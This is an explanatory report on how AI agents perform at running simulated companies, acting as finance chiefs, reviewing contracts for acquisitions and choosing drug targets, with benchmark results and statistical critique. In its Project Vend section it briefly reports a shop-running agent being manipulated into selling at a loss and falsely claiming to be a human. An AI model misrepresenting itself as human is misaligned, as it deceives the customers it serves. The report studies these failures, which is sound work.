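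The simulated customers belong to 26 groups with different budgets and standards. A customer subscribes if the product meets the minimum quality they would accept at that price, and cancels once no plan meets that minimum. The agent can't see these minimums, which competitors keep raising, and has to infer them from cancellations, support requests and complaints on simulated social media. Costs are due immediately, while income arrives on monthly billing days and product improvements can take weeks.

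Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times. The table gives a selection.

| Who ran the company | Final cash in the best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no LLM | $15.76 million | none in the one run reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
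| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | bankrupt by day 59 | 3 of 3 |

Only three models ended their best run with more money than they started with. Judging a model by its best run is generous, because a company gets only one attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol made more than $11 million in one attempt and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. All three attempts began with the same random seed, which fixes the simulator's chance events, so the agent's own choices presumably caused most of the difference.

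The fixed rules beat every agent, and they are very simple. Under them, the company sets three prices and never changes them. It targets one customer group, spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and $750 a day advertising to it, and buys more server capacity as usage grows. It ignores competitors' announcements and never negotiates.

The comparison favours the rules, though, because Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions in the same simulated market and reported the best. The rules also put advertising in the channel that the simulator's settings make most effective, which the agents had to discover by spending money. The result shows that an agent can write elaborate forecasting programs and still earn less than a few lines of fixed instructions, but not that a manager with a fixed plan would have beaten Claude Fable 5 without these advantages. A company could easily test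 such instructions alongside any agent it was considering.

The software around the model also affects performance. The agents worked in a simple set-up that cleared their history every simulated week, leaving only the notes they had written for themselves. When the researchers moved Claude Fable 5 to Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol to Codex, two commercial coding programs, both agents took far fewer steps per simulated day and earned less.

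Late feedback also makes such an agent hard to supervise. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 because the agent was paying for customers and product improvements whose returns came later. A supervisor told to halt the agent once it had lost a third of its money would have stopped the test's most successful run in its first month.

### How one run lost its customers

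Claude Opus 4.8's best run shows how a strong start can lead to trouble. Early on, the agent tried many approaches and built a larger customer base than Claude Fable 5 did. Once it had a cash reserve, it became more passive and switched to collecting income from its existing customers.

On day 231 the agent wrote a program to find out which customers were staying. About 16,000 subscriptions had come up for renewal that week, and roughly 13,700 of those customers, or 85%, had cancelled. Losses were worst among customers the agent classed as marginal, most of whom had joined later. All 10,600 marginal customers on one plan left. The company soon had no customers, with much of the 500 days still to go. It finished with $2.4 million, so the agent made money overall, but Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base to the end and finished with five times as much.

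The early choices may have contributed through several of the simulator's rules. When competitors raise customers' expectations, a company that has stopped improving its product loses its least committed customers first. Unhappy customers who cancel also damage its reputation, which makes replacements harder to find. Competitors copy general improvements faster than those made for one customer group. Claude Opus 4.8 spent 51% of its development money on improvements for specific groups, compared with 88% for Claude Fable 5. This explanation is an inference, since Chen and colleagues did not rerun the company with a different early strategy.

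### Two other benchmarks called CEO-Bench

In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave the same name to a separate benchmark. The model reads about a company with several business units, gets conflicting advice from four simulated executives (finance, technology, operations and marketing), and decides how much money to move between the units. Fixed rules score the plan on how well it weighs the advice and whether it is suitably bold, takes account of earlier decisions, and stays within the company's limits.

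Five mostly small models each went through 13 scenarios once. Nearly all their plans stayed within the limits, and every model was weakest at judging how bold to be. The top model, Gemma 4 27B, scored 73.9 overall. The conflict between the executives may be milder than in a real boardroom, because a single LLM wrote all four pieces of advice and chose among them in the same pass. The scores also measure how reasonable a plan looks, whereas the NovaMind agents faced the results of their plans.

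Weichsel (2026) announced another benchmark called CEO Bench, from the AI company Turing, with more than 500 finance and operations tasks set in a fictional maker of sleep products. A claim that a model leads on "CEO-Bench" therefore means little unless the benchmark's developer is named.

### A finance chief in a recession

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces EnterpriseArena, which tests agents as chief financial officers. The agent manages the finances of a consumer lender for 132 months, starting with $15 million, and the main danger is running out of money. Each month it can take one of three actions: close the books, which produces accurate accounts, try to raise money, or do nothing. An agent that closes the books every month therefore never raises any money, but if it never closes them it has to rely on partial records. Fundraising may fail, and if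 it succeeds the money takes one to six months to arrive.

Han and colleagues tested eleven LLMs, most of them five times, and report that 16% of runs lasted the full eleven years. That figure appears to exclude Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lasted the full eleven years in half of its runs. A simple average over all eleven models is 19%. Most companies failed between months 40 and 60, when the simulated economy turned down.

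In one failed run, the large model Qwen3.5-397B formed an optimistic plan at the start without checking the company's internal records, then spent the next two years producing forecasts that supported it. It never closed the books, and it put off raising money until cash was nearly gone. Since new money can take six months to arrive, a supervisor who first noticed the problem in the bank balance would also have been too late. GPT-5.4 also failed, after looking at the company's position in the first month and then doing nothing in 99% of the months that followed.

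The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did best, with an average score of $78.8 million, and survived four of its five runs. Han and colleagues conclude that a model's size does not predict its success. But the evidence that the small model is better than the large one is weak. The large model survived one of its five runs, and if the two were equally good, a gap that wide would occur by chance about 20% of the time.

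Two finance professionals took the same test. Both survived, and their average score was $152.2 million, nearly double that of the best model. They closed the books in 94% of months, raised large sums while the economy was still healthy, and held enough cash to get through the recession. But two people are a very small sample. They may also have known the simulator already, because they could be the two experts who checked its finances. Both pairs had "8+ and 14+ years" of experience.

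### Whether newer models manage better

On Back Bay Battery, the models of late 2025 did worse than earlier ones, but in Chen and colleagues' results the newer models did better. GPT-5.5's best completed run ended with about $33,000 and GPT-5.6 Sol's with $11.3 million, while Claude Opus 4.7 finished with about $71,000 and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. With three runs per model, some of this could be luck, but the differences are very large.

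The weakness that Allen and McDonald found may therefore have faded in 2026, or the NovaMind task may hide it, since the task measures success by a single sum of money and lets the agent analyse its own data. The last models in the published Back Bay results ran in December 2025, before any of these four came out. *BBB Benchmark* links to the public code, so other researchers with access to the simulation could test newer models over the same eight simulated years.

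### What the final score rewards

A simulation of a company needs a rule for valuing it on the last day, and the NovaMind score counts only cash. GPT-5.6 Sol had lost all its customers by day 420 of its best run, but the run still ranked second among all the models. A real owner would have been left with $11.3 million and no business. Claude Fable 5 still had about 7,000 customers in the last weeks of its best run, but they added to its score only what they paid before day 500.

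EnterpriseArena gives credit for a continuing business. For a company that survives, the score is

5 × last year's revenue + cash − $5,000 × number of tool calls.

However, the formula counts cash from investors in full and deducts nothing for the shares they receive. The two professionals raised an average of $207.1 million and ended with $136.7 million in cash, which made up about 90% of their score. Counting the $15 million it started with, the company had used up roughly $85 million. Raising money before a recession takes skill, but in a real company the new shareholders would own a large part of what remained.

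The simulated economy in EnterpriseArena also follows the same path in every run. Collecting as much cash as possible in the first twenty months works very well when a recession arrives in year four, but the same strategy might have seemed too cautious had the economy kept growing. The researchers would have to run the agents through several different economic histories to distinguish good judgement from a strategy that happened to suit this one.

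The simulators also leave out some of the difficulties of running a company. NovaMind's product is a single quality number, and Chen and colleagues omitted legal compliance, security and fundraising. The finance chief in EnterpriseArena has no board of directors to persuade. An agent could do well in any of these simulations without having to satisfy a regulator or merge two sales teams, as the pump maker would if it bought its rival.

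### Shops with real customers

The closest real-world trials have been much smaller. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from February 2025, run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent managed the stock and set the prices. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, its instructions were to make a profit, and it would be bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through the office messaging system.

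The shop lost money in this first phase. Anthropic reports that employees talked the agent into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point the agent claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

These losses came from a weakness that the simulations barely test. NovaMind's business clients bargain, but a formula sets the highest price each will accept, and they can't flatter the agent or invent a hard-luck story. Chen and colleagues chose fixed rules because in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, an LLM plays the suppliers and can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. In the second version of that simulation, Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average over a simulated year, but this is little evidence of how it would handle office staff trying to get free goods.

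People also intervened in the shop in a way that the simulations don't allow, since a bankrupt NovaMind run ends. After the shop's losses, Anthropic and Andon Labs started a second phase with an upgraded model. They put a second agent, "Seymour Cash", in charge of the shopkeeper, to set business goals and approve strategies. Andon Labs handled the logistics. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the shop then made money. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, although The Decoder called the results of the new hierarchy mixed.

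Anthropic and Andon Labs introduced the better model and the new manager in the same phase, so the improvement can't be credited to either one. They could separate the two effects by running the upgraded shopkeeper without its manager. That test would also show whether one agent can usefully check another, which matters to a company that hopes to supervise its agents with fewer people.

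## Due diligence: reviewing a company before buying it

If the pump manufacturer's board decides to pursue its rival, due diligence comes next. This work suits an LLM better than running a company does, because most of the answers are already in the rival's files. A lawyer who doubts an answer can read the relevant clause in the contract. But she won't know to check a clause the system never showed her, and the buyer could lose a major customer because of it.

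### From the data room to the memo

The seller puts its documents in a virtual data room, a secure website that the buyer's advisers can search. The buyer must first check whether it may use AI on them. Some sellers' nondisclosure agreements now forbid uploading files to public AI platforms, or require the seller's consent before anyone uses AI in the review, according to the lawyer Alex Jones (cited in CFO Dive, 2026).

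*From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven et al., 2026) describes LEXI, a system that covers most of the legal review. Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institute are developing it with the law firm GÖRG. LEXI first sorts the documents into 72 types, distinguishing a lease from a loan agreement, for example, and identifies which of the target's companies each document concerns. The system can assign a type directly when only one seems plausible, but a lawyer chooses when several do.

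The document's type determines which questions the system tries to answer about it. For a customer contract, one question might be whether it has a change-of-control clause. If the supplier gets a new owner, such a clause lets the customer terminate the contract or requires the supplier to notify the customer or get its consent. The system returns an answer with the supporting passages and page numbers, and labels it as copied from the text, inferred, or not found. Software then searches the document for each quoted passage and highlights those it finds. A lawyer confirms, corrects or rejects the answer.

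Errors in sorting documents carry forward into the rest of the review. If the system files a customer contract as an insurance policy, it may never check it for terms on a change of owner. Hübers and colleagues tested the sorting on 149 documents from two real German deals. With reasoning mode on, GPT-5.4's first suggestion was the right main type for 98.1% of the documents in one deal and 95.2% in the other. Counting its second and third suggestions raised the figures only to 98.7% and 95.9%. When the model was wrong, it usually did not offer the right answer as an alternative, and a lawyer who looked only at doubtful cases would have missed most of the errors.

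The evidence on extraction is more limited. An expert checked 41 answers and found them all correct, but a system with a 7% error rate would also get 41 in a row right about one time in twenty. LEXI also does not yet match amendments to the contracts they change, so a lawyer has to notice if a later amendment deleted the change-of-control clause.

Financial checks run alongside the legal review. *A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* (2026) describes agents that fetch a company's official filings, extract figures from the scanned pages and keep a citation for each figure. If the filings are unavailable, the system uses commercial databases. It is designed to show missing data as a gap instead of guessing. Analysts can then compare the figures with the seller's and judge which earnings are likely to recur.

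When the documents have gaps, the buyer asks the seller about them. Software can draft the questions, but the deal team has to decide which to send, since a question can reveal what worries the buyer. Faster drafting also doesn't speed up the seller's answers.

In LEXI, lawyers rate the risk of each finding, and the system is not allowed to change their ratings when it drafts the report. It uses only findings that a lawyer has reviewed and leaves a topic blank if it has no reviewed findings. The deal team can use the report in its memo to the investment committee, which approves purchases. Hübers and colleagues have not yet formally tested the report drafting.

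People still decide on the price, the terms and whether to walk away. If the review shows that a customer accounting for a fifth of the rival's sales can leave after a takeover, the pump maker can offer less, make the customer's consent a condition of the purchase, or drop the deal. The choice depends on how badly the directors want the rival and what its owners would accept, and the data room contains neither. Deloitte's (2026) survey of American dealmakers found that only about a third of organisations use or are piloting AI in negotiation.

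### How well models read contracts

Most controlled tests use CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts. Law students supervised by experienced lawyers marked 41 kinds of clause in them, including change of control. A model can miss a clause or report one that isn't in the contract.

Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, ran four models on all 510 contracts, three times each.

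| Model | Clauses missed | False alarms where there was no clause |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 7.7% |

Gemini missed the fewest clauses but raised the most false alarms, and Llama did the opposite. Llama had the highest overall accuracy, at 89.0%, even though it missed the most clauses, because most of the possible clauses are absent from any given contract and a model that flags few clauses is right about those. A buyer would probably prefer Gemini, since a lawyer can dismiss a false alarm in minutes.

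In roughly half the cases where a model correctly detected a clause, its account of the content failed a strict comparison with the experts' version. The failure rate was 65% to 74% for amounts and obligations and 29% to 35% for dates. Another LLM graded the answers, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. Most of the errors concerned a clause's scope. For example, a model might report that a customer can terminate after a takeover but get wrong which takeovers count. Even when two models had nearly the same overall error rate, one could tend to drop conditions while the other tended to add them.

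Yadav and Gurugubelli then had copies of a smaller model check one another's work. One copy challenged each finding, another defended it with quotations from the contract, and others searched the text again and ruled on the dispute. On 120 contracts, this cut the number of invented clauses by 45%. This is some evidence that one agent can usefully check another, at least when both can consult the source.

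Models have more trouble finding rare clauses. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 102 CUAD contracts and scored them with F1, which combines the share of reported clauses that were right with the share of real clauses found, with 1 as a perfect score. GPT-4.1 mini had the best overall score, 0.64. It scored about 0.9 on clauses stating which law governs a contract but close to zero on uncapped liability, where a breach could cost the company an unlimited amount. The small model Gemma 3 4B never wrongly answered that a contract had no relevant clause, but it scored only 0.19 overall, presumably because it reported something for almost every question. A vendor's claim that its tool "never misses a clause" therefore means little without the number of false alarms.

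These tests may overstate the models' ability, because CUAD has been public since 2021 and its contracts may be in their training data. They also lack a human comparison. In February 2025, Vals AI, which evaluates AI products, used questions from law firms to compare four commercial legal tools with lawyers who did not know they were in a study. In extracting specific information, the lawyers scored 71% and the tools between 64% and 75%. In answering questions about a document, the lawyers scored 70% and the best tool, Harvey Assistant, scored 95%. The lawyers lost marks on these questions partly because their short answers left out details. Vals AI had a customer relationship with at least one of the vendors, and vendors could withdraw from a task before publication.

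The tools' mistakes followed patterns that a reviewer can look for. They often stopped after the first relevant clause. One contract had three disclaimers of warranty, and no tool found all three. Some tools did not recognise a clause unless the contract used the clause's usual name. Combining several documents was hard for both the tools and the lawyers. One question required 40 items from three credit agreements, and the best tool got 62% of them, while the lawyers got 39%.

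### From findings to a price

A clause matters to the investment committee because of how it affects the deal. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can work out that effect. It used 21 tasks built from anonymised deal records, each with a data room of about 19 files. People would need an average of 27 hours per task. Finance professionals wrote about 84 criteria per task, covering the result, the evidence used and the judgement behind it.

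In one task, a seller wants $50.5 million at completion and another $3 million if two products go into production. The agent has to recommend a price to an investment committee that meets the same afternoon. In their solution, the experts multiply sustainable earnings of $7.52 million by 8.735, the ratio of value to earnings at comparable companies, to value the business at $65.7 million. Subtracting debt and a small adjustment for working capital leaves $53.9 million for the shares. The experts recommend offering $50.8 million in cash, with no later payment.

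An early mistake in such a calculation can make the final result badly wrong. In this case, the experts first worked out from the records that the company had earned $7.18 million in 2025, then adjusted that to the sustainable figure. An agent that skipped the adjustment would have valued the company almost $3 million too low, even with perfect arithmetic. Hahn and colleagues often saw errors of this kind. In a lending task, agents used the right method to work out how much a company could borrow, but started from the wrong earnings figure. In another, they applied the payment rules correctly to a forecast that left out a sales channel.

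The best system, GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of the criteria, but three other models scored too close to it for the test to distinguish them. One wrong input can make a system fail many criteria, so the number of failed criteria overstates the number of separate mistakes. Hahn and colleagues graded only AI systems, so it is unclear how many criteria a competent analyst would meet.

Agents also found important facts and did nothing with them. In one acquisition, moving the closing date would have lowered the offer the buyer needed to make by $1.25 million. Several leading models noticed that the buyer could choose the date, but none used this to lower the offer. A supervisor who checked only whether the memo's facts were correct would also have missed the saving.

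Results on legal work are similar. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) cites an October 2026 test by Vals AI in which the leading model fully passed about a quarter of the long legal assignments, which were written by the company Harvey. Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, which publishes its own legal benchmarks, but this figure does not depend on them.

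### How much shorter a deal becomes

LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the tools in the Vals AI study answered between six and 80 times faster than the lawyers. That comparison leaves out the time a lawyer then spends checking the tool's answer.

Other large multiples are estimates. *Parthenon Law* (2026) puts an agent's speed on Harvey's assignments at about 70 times a lawyer's, based on estimated times of ten minutes for the agent and 12.6 hours for the lawyer. Nobody timed the agent or had lawyers do the same assignments.

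Experiments that time people working with a tool find smaller gains. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) summarises one by Nielsen and colleagues, in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time. In the paper's own randomised trial, people reviewed debt-collection cases faster and more accurately with an AI assistant. Neither experiment involved contracts, and students reading complaints may save more or less time than lawyers in a data room. Hübers and colleagues say they still have to measure review and editing time.

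The cycle-time formula from the first section shows how much these speeds shorten the whole deal. If document review takes 30% of a deal and becomes four times faster, the new duration is 0.7 + 0.3/4 = 0.775 of the old one, so the deal is 22.5% shorter. If review takes only 30% less time, as Nielsen and colleagues measured, the deal is 9% shorter. Even an instant review would shorten the deal by only 30%.

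The consultancy McKinsey has published two estimates of how much generative AI speeds up whole deals, and they seem to disagree. CFO Dive (2026) cites McKinsey figures that generative AI shortened deals by 10% to 30% and cut costs by roughly 20%. A spokesperson said the figures came from a survey in February 2025. McKinsey's *Gen AI in M&A* reports about the same cost saving, but 40% of its respondents had deal cycles 30% to 50% faster.

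A chart in McKinsey's *AI meets M&A* suggests why the estimates differ. In it, 40% of respondents put faster deals among their top three benefits. The higher estimate therefore seems to describe people for whom speed was a main benefit. If they saved 30% to 50% and everyone else saved nothing, the average saving would be 12% to 20%, which lies within the lower estimate. McKinsey does not give this explanation itself; it is an inference from the chart.

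Respondents may also have measured deal time from different starting points. One software company in McKinsey's article used a search tool to score more than 500 possible targets in less than a day. A buyer that counts the search for targets as part of the deal can report a larger time saving than one that starts counting when the data room opens. If document review takes about 30% of the time spent on a deal, speeding it up can't by itself explain the largest reported savings.

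### How many buyers use it

Surveys of adoption vary even more than those of speed, mainly because they count different things. Deloitte asks whether an organisation uses AI anywhere in its deals. Accenture surveyed 650 senior dealmakers and executives for *The dawn of the agentic deal*, by Neely, Husaim and colleagues, and CFO Dive reports the survey's figures for investment before and after a deal. The data-room company Datasite asked 1,000 dealmakers about regular use in due diligence (*Most Dealmakers Say Human-Only Decision-Making Is No Longer Defensible in Complex Deals*, 2026). Bain & Company's *Global M&A poised to sustain momentum in 2026 after great rebound* (2026) uses a stricter measure of adoption.

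| Survey | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Any use of AI in deals | 90% |
| Deloitte | Use across several stages of a deal | 37% |
| Accenture | Investment in generative AI before the deal closes | 46%, up from 31% in 2024 |
| Accenture | Investment in generative AI after the deal closes | 27%, up from 18% in 2024 |
| Datasite | AI regularly embedded in due diligence | 50% |
| Bain & Company | Systematic use, or processes redesigned around AI | one in three |

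All of these are self-reports, and nobody checked the answers against records of actual deals. A firm can truthfully report using AI if one associate used a chatbot to summarise a lease. McKinsey, Deloitte, Accenture and Bain sell advice on deals, Datasite sells software for them, and all five gain if buyers believe that their competitors are already using AI. Deloitte's summary also suggests that the tools may work better in "specialized hands".

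The 90% is also only slightly higher than the 86% in Deloitte (2025), so most of the change is in how much firms use the tools. Use varies by country too. In a Swiss survey, Deloitte found that 78% of practitioners used AI before a deal closed, but only 8% used it when merging the companies afterwards, compared with 52% in its American study.

Dealmakers generally keep a person in the process. In Datasite's survey, 58% said they rely on human review to trust AI output, and 45% said signing a deal should always remain a human decision. That review is more or less useful depending on what the reviewer looks at.

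### What a clean sample can show

Suppose the rival has 10,000 contracts, of which 50 contain a change-of-control clause, and the system finds 95% of those, missing 2.5 on average. If it raises almost no false alarms, about 9,950 contracts remain unflagged. The reviewer doesn't know how many contracts contain the clause or what share of them the system finds. She picks 300 unflagged contracts at random, reads them all and finds no such clause.

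If *m* of the *N* unflagged contracts contain the clause, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes none of them is about

(1 − *n*/*N*)^*m*.

At 95% confidence, she can rule out any *m* for which that chance is below 5%. With 300 checks, she can rule out 98 or more missed contracts. Her clean sample is therefore compatible with as many as 97 misses, about twice the number of clauses in this example.

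To show that the system missed at most four contracts, she would have to check about 4,500, nearly half the pile, and find none that it missed. If the system did miss two or three, a sample that large would probably include at least one, and she would then have to read even more to establish the same limit.

A smaller sample can still detect a system that has failed badly, for example because it could not read a whole folder of scanned contracts, but it is a poor way to distinguish a good system from a mediocre one. If the system had missed 20 of the 50 clauses, a sample of 300 would still contain none of the missed clauses more than half the time.

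The reviewer can use her hours better by targeting her checks than by sampling at random. She could read the contracts of the rival's 200 largest customers in full, whether or not the system flagged them, because a missed clause there could change the price. She could also search the unflagged contracts for words such as "control", "merger" and "ownership". One of the lawyers interviewed for *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) described checking a colleague's work in a similar way, by searching for keywords to find anything missed and then scrolling through the whole contract. Because of automation bias, a reviewer who trusts the system may skip these checks and not catch the clauses it missed.

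False alarms also take up her time. At Gemini 3 Flash's average false-alarm rate, the system would wrongly flag about 1,900 of the 9,950 contracts without the clause. She would have to read nearly 2,000 flagged contracts to confirm the clause in fewer than 50 of them, though that is only a fifth of the original pile.

Testing the system only on contracts known to contain the clause requires far fewer contracts. If it finds the clause in all of 59 such contracts, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it finds at least 95% of them, provided the test contracts resemble the rival's. That condition can easily fail. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, tuned an older extraction model on 62 contracts, aiming to find 90% of the marked passages. On 102 other contracts from the same collection, the model found 82.2%. At that rate, a system would miss about nine of the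 rival's 50 clauses instead of five.

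## Drug discovery: choosing targets and molecules

Choosing which molecule to develop into a drug is as much a strategic decision as buying a rival company, but it is easier to study. Every candidate has to go through similar tests in cells, animals and patients, and many of the results become public. The results so far suggest that AI makes part of the choice much faster, but there is little evidence that it leads to better choices.

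### From a target to an approved drug

Drug discovery usually starts with a target, most often a protein that helps cause the disease and that a drug could block. Alex Zhavoronkov, founder of the drug-discovery company Insilico Medicine, told the investment bank TD Securities that many proteins play a part in a disease. He said a company usually has to narrow them down to one because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants a mechanism the company can explain.

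Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on the target and make improved versions of it. The company selects the best version, called the preclinical candidate, for the safety studies required before human trials. If those studies go well, the company asks a regulator for permission to test the molecule in people as an investigational new drug (IND). Three phases of trials follow, and the regulator then decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug.

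| Stage | What software can propose | What tests the proposal | Who decides whether to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A ranked list of proteins | Patient tissue, cells and animals | The company's scientists |
| Molecule | Structures that should act on the target | Laboratory tests of the molecules that chemists make | The company's scientists |
| Preclinical candidate | Predicted dose and side effects | Animal studies of benefit and harm | The company's management |
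| Start of human trials | Drafts of the application | Formal safety studies | The regulator |
| Phase 1 | Doses to try | Safety in a small group, often healthy volunteers | The company |
| Phase 2 | Which patients to include, and a forecast of the result | Safety and first signs of benefit in a limited number of patients | The company |
| Phase 3 | The same as in phase 2 | Benefit and harm in a larger group | The company |
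| Approval | Drafts of the application | The whole record | The regulator |

People take every binding decision in this sequence, so formally they remain in command. But nobody tests a protein that the software ranked 500th.

The tests also give results at different speeds. Chemists can find out within weeks whether a molecule binds to its target, but they may not learn whether the target was the right one until patients take the drug. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) note in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that a wrong target often shows up as a failure in phase 2, years after the company chose it. Software that learns from results therefore gets far more feedback on the molecules it designs than on the targets it chooses.

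### How software ranked the target for rentosertib

Rentosertib is Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Half of untreated patients die within two to three years. Ren and colleagues, most of whom work for Insilico, describe how the company arrived at the drug.

The company's target-finding software, PandaOmics, started from measurements of gene activity and other molecular data in patients' tissue. It combined several methods that each ranked genes separately. Some looked for genes that behave differently in diseased tissue, or that are close to known disease genes in the network of interactions between proteins. Others searched papers, grant applications and clinical trial records.

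The researchers themselves narrowed the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, and filtered the candidates for novelty and for whether a small molecule could block the protein. A kinase called TNIK ranked first among the top five candidates. Another target might have ranked first if they had chosen a different protein family or a looser novelty filter, so the company's scientists had a larger part in choosing TNIK than the phrase "AI-discovered target" suggests.

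The target was also only partly new. Nobody had studied TNIK as a drug target in this lung disease, but Ren and colleagues cite earlier research that ties it to several of the pathways that drive fibrosis. Insilico Medicine (2026) nevertheless quotes Zuojun Xu, who leads the drug's phase 3 trial, as saying that nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis.

To check its software, Insilico trained models on data from before a certain date and tested whether they could predict which targets the drug industry turned to afterwards. The cutoff sensibly keeps the answers out of the training data, but the test measures how well a model predicts companies' interest, and most targets that interest companies never lead to a drug. It would be better to test whether models can predict which targets later produced drugs that worked, but there are far fewer such targets to learn from.

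### From first molecules to first human tests

Other researchers had already published the three-dimensional structure of TNIK and two molecules that block it, which gave the team a good starting point for design. They targeted the pocket where the enzyme binds ATP, the molecule that supplies its energy. They set up a second program, Chemistry42, to generate molecules that would attach to a particular spot in the pocket and reach into a cavity behind it. That cavity varies more between kinases than the pocket does, so a molecule that fits it is less likely to block the wrong enzyme.

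Chemists synthesised some of the proposed molecules and tested them. The first ones blocked TNIK at very low concentrations but would have made poor drugs, because liver preparations broke them down too quickly, they interfered with enzymes that process other medicines, and they barely dissolved in water. Inexpensive laboratory tests revealed these early errors by the software before any animal or person had taken the molecules. Further rounds of design and testing fixed enough of these problems to produce rentosertib.

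In a panel of kinases, rentosertib blocked TNIK most strongly, but at somewhat higher concentrations it also blocked others, several of which contribute to fibrosis. If the drug helps patients, some of the benefit may therefore come from proteins that the software did not pick. However, the researchers also reversed some of the same changes in cultured cells by reducing TNIK without the drug, which is evidence for TNIK's role. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* counts the case as support for AI-assisted target selection and design where the target is already well characterised, a narrower claim than one about all targets.

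According to Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, the software identified TNIK in 2019 and the company nominated its candidate 18 months later, in February 2021. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates* puts the cost at about $2 million, including several animal studies. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* puts the out-of-pocket cost at about $150,000, but warns that such figures come from the companies themselves.

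Human testing began in 2021 with a phase 0 trial, in which volunteers took a dose too small to have any effect. Healthy people in New Zealand and China then took part in two phase 1 trials, one of them with 78 participants. Insilico Medicine says it went from hypothesis to phase 1 success in under 30 months. *AI Meets IPF*, a later article from the company, gives 30 months as the time from the start of the project "to clinical testing". If that means the start of the human trials, the two endpoints could be many months apart.

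### Seventy-one patients over twelve weeks

In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients at hospitals across China received one of three dose schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. About half of the patients were also taking one of the two drugs then approved for the disease. The trial mainly tested safety. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the results for each group.

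| Treatment | Patients | Any adverse event | Serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 (18%) |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 (11%) |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 (22%) |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 (39%) |

An adverse event here is any medical problem that appears during treatment, whatever its cause. The company's announcement calls serious events "rare", but seven patients out of 18 is not rare. With groups this small, a gap as wide as that between the 60 mg and placebo groups would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so the trial neither shows nor rules out that the higher dose is dangerous. The review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* reports no treatment-related serious events at the highest dose, but this depends on a judgement about what caused each event. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons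 for stopping treatment.

The more widely quoted result concerns forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 mL) and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group (interval for the change −116.1 to 75.6 mL). According to *TechBio 3.0*, patients begin to benefit noticeably from a change of about 80 mL.

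The effect of the drug is the difference between the two groups, 118.7 mL. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, that difference could be anything from a loss of about 10 mL to a gain of about 250 mL. The drug probably had an effect, but the trial doesn't quite rule out no effect at the usual 95% standard. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* describes the 98.4 mL as a statistically significant improvement "versus placebo", but that figure is a change over time, not a difference between the groups.

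A single patient could shift these averages considerably. *Insilico Medicine Reports Benchmarks for its AI-Designed Therapeutics* (Petrov, 2025) gives an earlier figure for the placebo group, a fall of 62.3 mL, whereas the company later published a fall of 20.3 mL. Insilico Medicine says that one version of the analysis leaves out a placebo patient whose two measurements before treatment differed by more than 600 mL. This exclusion probably explains the difference, although the company does not say so. Removing one patient who had gained about 650 mL would turn an average fall of 20.3 mL across 17 people into a fall of about 62 mL.

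Xu said that the groups were small and that larger studies would have to confirm the findings. A separate American trial was still recruiting in June 2025. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* gives its planned size as 60 patients.

### Rentosertib in late 2026

Insilico announced the start of phase 3 in July 2026 and the first dose in September. The trial is to follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks and compare how fast lung capacity declines on the drug and on a placebo. According to Insilico Medicine, no regulator has approved the drug yet. Xu expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 "under favorable conditions". Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators also cleared a phase 1 trial of an inhaled version in April 2026.

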